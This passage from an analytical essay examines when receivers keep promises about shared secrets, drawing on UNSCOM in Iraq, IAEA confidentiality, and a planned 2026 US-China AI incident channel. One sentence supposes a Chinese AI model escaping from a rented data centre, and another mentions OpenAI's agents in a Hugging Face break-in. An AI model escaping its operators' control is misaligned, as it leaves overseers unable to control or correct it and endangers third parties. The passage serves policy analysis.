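To find out whether real mediators keep their promises to quit, Hörner and colleagues examined 134 attempts to settle disputes between countries over territory, seas and rivers. In about 42% of the attempts that failed, the mediator did not try again with the same two countries for at least ten years, which they count as quitting. Mediators who had quit at least once handled 116 of the 134 attempts. This fits the idea that disputants value mediators who are willing to leave, but mediators who take on many disputes also have more opportunities to quit.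 Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is imprecise, and it doesn't test whether mediators kept secrets.

A mediator's threat to quit also depends on the parties having no other mediator to turn to. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 led to widespread violence, Kofi Annan agreed to mediate on condition that other governments and would-be mediators backed his talks and did not start their own. When the two sides stalled, he suspended the talks, and they began to negotiate more seriously, partly because they had no alternative talks to join. Two AI developers that could choose among several mediators would have less to fear if one mediator quit.

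### The inspectors in Iraq

The best-known failure of a promise about how shared information would be used occurred in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to carry out most of the inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear ones.

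UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 its investigations led Iraq to admit that it had run a biological weapons programme. Iraq had hidden documents and equipment with the help of its security services, so the inspectors also studied how those services communicated and moved around. Because some units in those services also protected Saddam Hussein, the information that inspectors needed to find a hidden file could also help a foreign government overthrow or kill him.

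UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so governments lent it experts and the United States lent it a spy plane. In the mid-1990s its inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to hear officials arrange to hide evidence. In March 1999 Barton Gellman of *The Washington Post* reported, citing government employees and documents, that American intelligence had hidden its own equipment in UNSCOM's camera-monitoring system for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

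By then the inspections had collapsed. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

We can't attribute that refusal to the spying alone. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, when it had real weapons programmes to hide, and the bombing would have been reason enough to keep them out. But the revelations made Iraq's old accusations of espionage more believable and helped discredit UNSCOM among other governments. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were on the UN's payroll instead of their own governments'. Its head, Hans Blix, would accept intelligence from governments but said the commission must not give any in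 return.

The misuse may also have hurt the United States. Without inspectors in Iraq, it knew much less about the country's weapons, and it invaded in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq still had large stockpiles. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. So a government can give up a valuable source of information for a smaller short-term gain, particularly if the agency that benefits from the misuse isn't the one that will need the source later.

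### How the atomic energy agency keeps secrets

The IAEA's regular inspections have a better record. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must report their nuclear material to the agency and let its inspectors check it. Many of these states have companies that compete to build reactors or enrich uranium, so the states feared from the start that inspectors would take industrial secrets.

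The standard inspection agreement gives them several protections:

- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job.
- It may not pass on what it learns to other governments or companies, apart from specific information that its governing board needs.
- A state can keep especially sensitive design information at home and let the agency examine it there.
- A state can object to an individual inspector.

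These rules were hard to apply at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Inspectors had to confirm that a plant was not making material for bombs, but they might have learned how to build centrifuges by looking closely at them. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology, some of them commercial rivals, agreed to short-notice visits to the halls where the machines ran, with limits on what inspectors could see. The most famous theft of centrifuge designs was by someone working in the industry, not an inspector. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took them in the 1970s while he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco.

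The agency's confidentiality has not been perfect. Journalists often obtain its restricted reports on Iran within hours. Iran has also accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel, which the agency denies. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Thefts of information could also have occurred without becoming known, because a successful spy has no reason to reveal them.

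Still, the contrast with Iraq suggests that a promise lasts longer if the receiver has less to gain by breaking it. UNSCOM depended on staff and equipment from governments that wanted Saddam Hussein gone. Most countries under regular IAEA inspection face no such enemy, and they can withdraw cooperation if the agency betrays them. A disclosure scheme for the United States and China would partly resemble both cases. Either country could walk out, since neither has lost a war to the other, but each has strong military reasons to exploit what it learns.

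The agency has protected some kinds of information better than others. Its restricted reports on Iran contain politically useful conclusions, such as how much enriched uranium the country has, that can be leaked in a single sentence. Leaking a working centrifuge design requires passing on much more information. A developer's position in the AI race is like the uranium figure, so it will probably be harder to keep secret than a training method.

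### What followed the disclosures of 2026

In September 2026 US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so we cannot count that inquiry as a consequence of the disclosure.

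Hawley's inquiry is a better candidate, but it doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because OpenAI published its account without any guarantee about how others would use it. Hugging Face had also already announced the attack, and a senator might have investigated OpenAI just as eagerly if outsiders had identified its agents first. To measure how much disclosure hurts developers, we would need to compare similar incidents that they disclosed with ones they hid until someone found out.

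OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to early signs of trouble. Any investigator or plaintiff would find that admission useful. Other developers may therefore take it as a warning, and their lawyers might advise leaving such admissions out of their own disclosures.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents but have little experience of doing so. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (July 2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

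After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American fact sheet does not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

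On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller account in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

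Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as reporting that Xi wanted the countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. Reports of the summit describe talks between the leaders but no separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

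Bessent said after the talks that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first described this as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as a much narrower rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so neither government can point to a text if they later disagree about its scope.

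The public descriptions of the incident channel do not mention any limit on how the receiving government may use a report. Suppose China warned the United States that a Chinese model had escaped from a rented data centre in a third country. American officials could use the warning to protect hospitals and banks, but the Commerce Department could also cite it to justify restricting such rentals further. Bessent said on 20 November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials might reasonably expect him to use an incident report to support that argument.

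Older agreements offer better wording. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The convention on nuclear accidents that countries adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, also lists what a notification must contain, such as the time, place and likely cause of the accident. Other countries may use the information freely unless the notifying country provides it in confidence.

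An AI agreement could copy these clauses, but a confidentiality clause would not stop a government from quietly using a report to plan its next chip controls. Even without such a clause, the channel may still be useful if a government fears being blamed for a deliberate attack more than new restrictions. But the receiver would have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

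### Making a promise worth keeping

Repeated dealings give the receiver a reason to keep its promise, because a betrayed discloser can stop sharing. Suppose each exchange of information is worth $2 million to the receiver, and after every exchange there is a 90% chance of another. Future exchanges are then worth $18 million on average. If a betrayal were certain to be discovered and end the exchanges, the receiver would keep its promise unless it could gain more than $18 million by breaking it. If the betrayal had only a 50% chance of being discovered, that threshold would fall to $9 million.

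The limit falls much further if the parties expect the relationship to end soon. With only a 50% chance of another exchange, the future exchanges are worth $2 million. Rivals who believe the race is nearly over therefore have the least reason to keep a promise, and they may also hold the most valuable secrets then.

A long relationship also makes the ratchet effect worse. With a 90% chance of dealing with the government again each year, the developer whose tests cost $2 million would lose an average of $27 million by admitting that cost. With a 50% chance, it would lose only $3 million. Expecting future dealings can therefore protect a developer's methods from theft, but it also gives the developer more reason to lie about its costs.

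Reputation can help with both problems if the receiver deals with many disclosers. If a regulator exploited one developer's honesty and the others found out, they would disclose less to it. Confidentiality makes it harder for them to find out, because a developer that complains publicly about the misuse of its secret may have to reveal part of it.

Both sides could also share secrets of similar value, so that each can punish the other. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces and inspected each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. Each country could stop sharing new information but couldn't take back what the other had already learned. This approach also suits equals better than a leader and a laggard, because the leader's methods are usually worth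 more.

Deletion works best when only a machine has processed the secret, because people can't prove that they have forgotten a training technique they read about. A sealed program can prove that it kept nothing. If the information is misused, a court or regulator can sometimes undo part of the harm by ordering a company to destroy what it built with it. In 2021, the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on photos from customers the company had misled. This remedy requires someone to detect the misuse and an authority with power over both parties.

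It is safer to remove the receiver's ability to misuse information before sharing it. A developer can fix a security flaw before describing it, or cancel a stolen password before reporting the theft. NASA does something similar when it returns the strip of a safety report that has the pilot's name on it, so even a future administrator who wanted to break the agency's promise could not look the name up.

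No fix can make it harmless for a developer to reveal its position in the race, but that information becomes less useful to rivals as they release new models. A developer could therefore give its test results to a third party that publishes them six months later. Rivals would learn much less about its current lead, but they might not be warned about a dangerous model until after they had built one like it.
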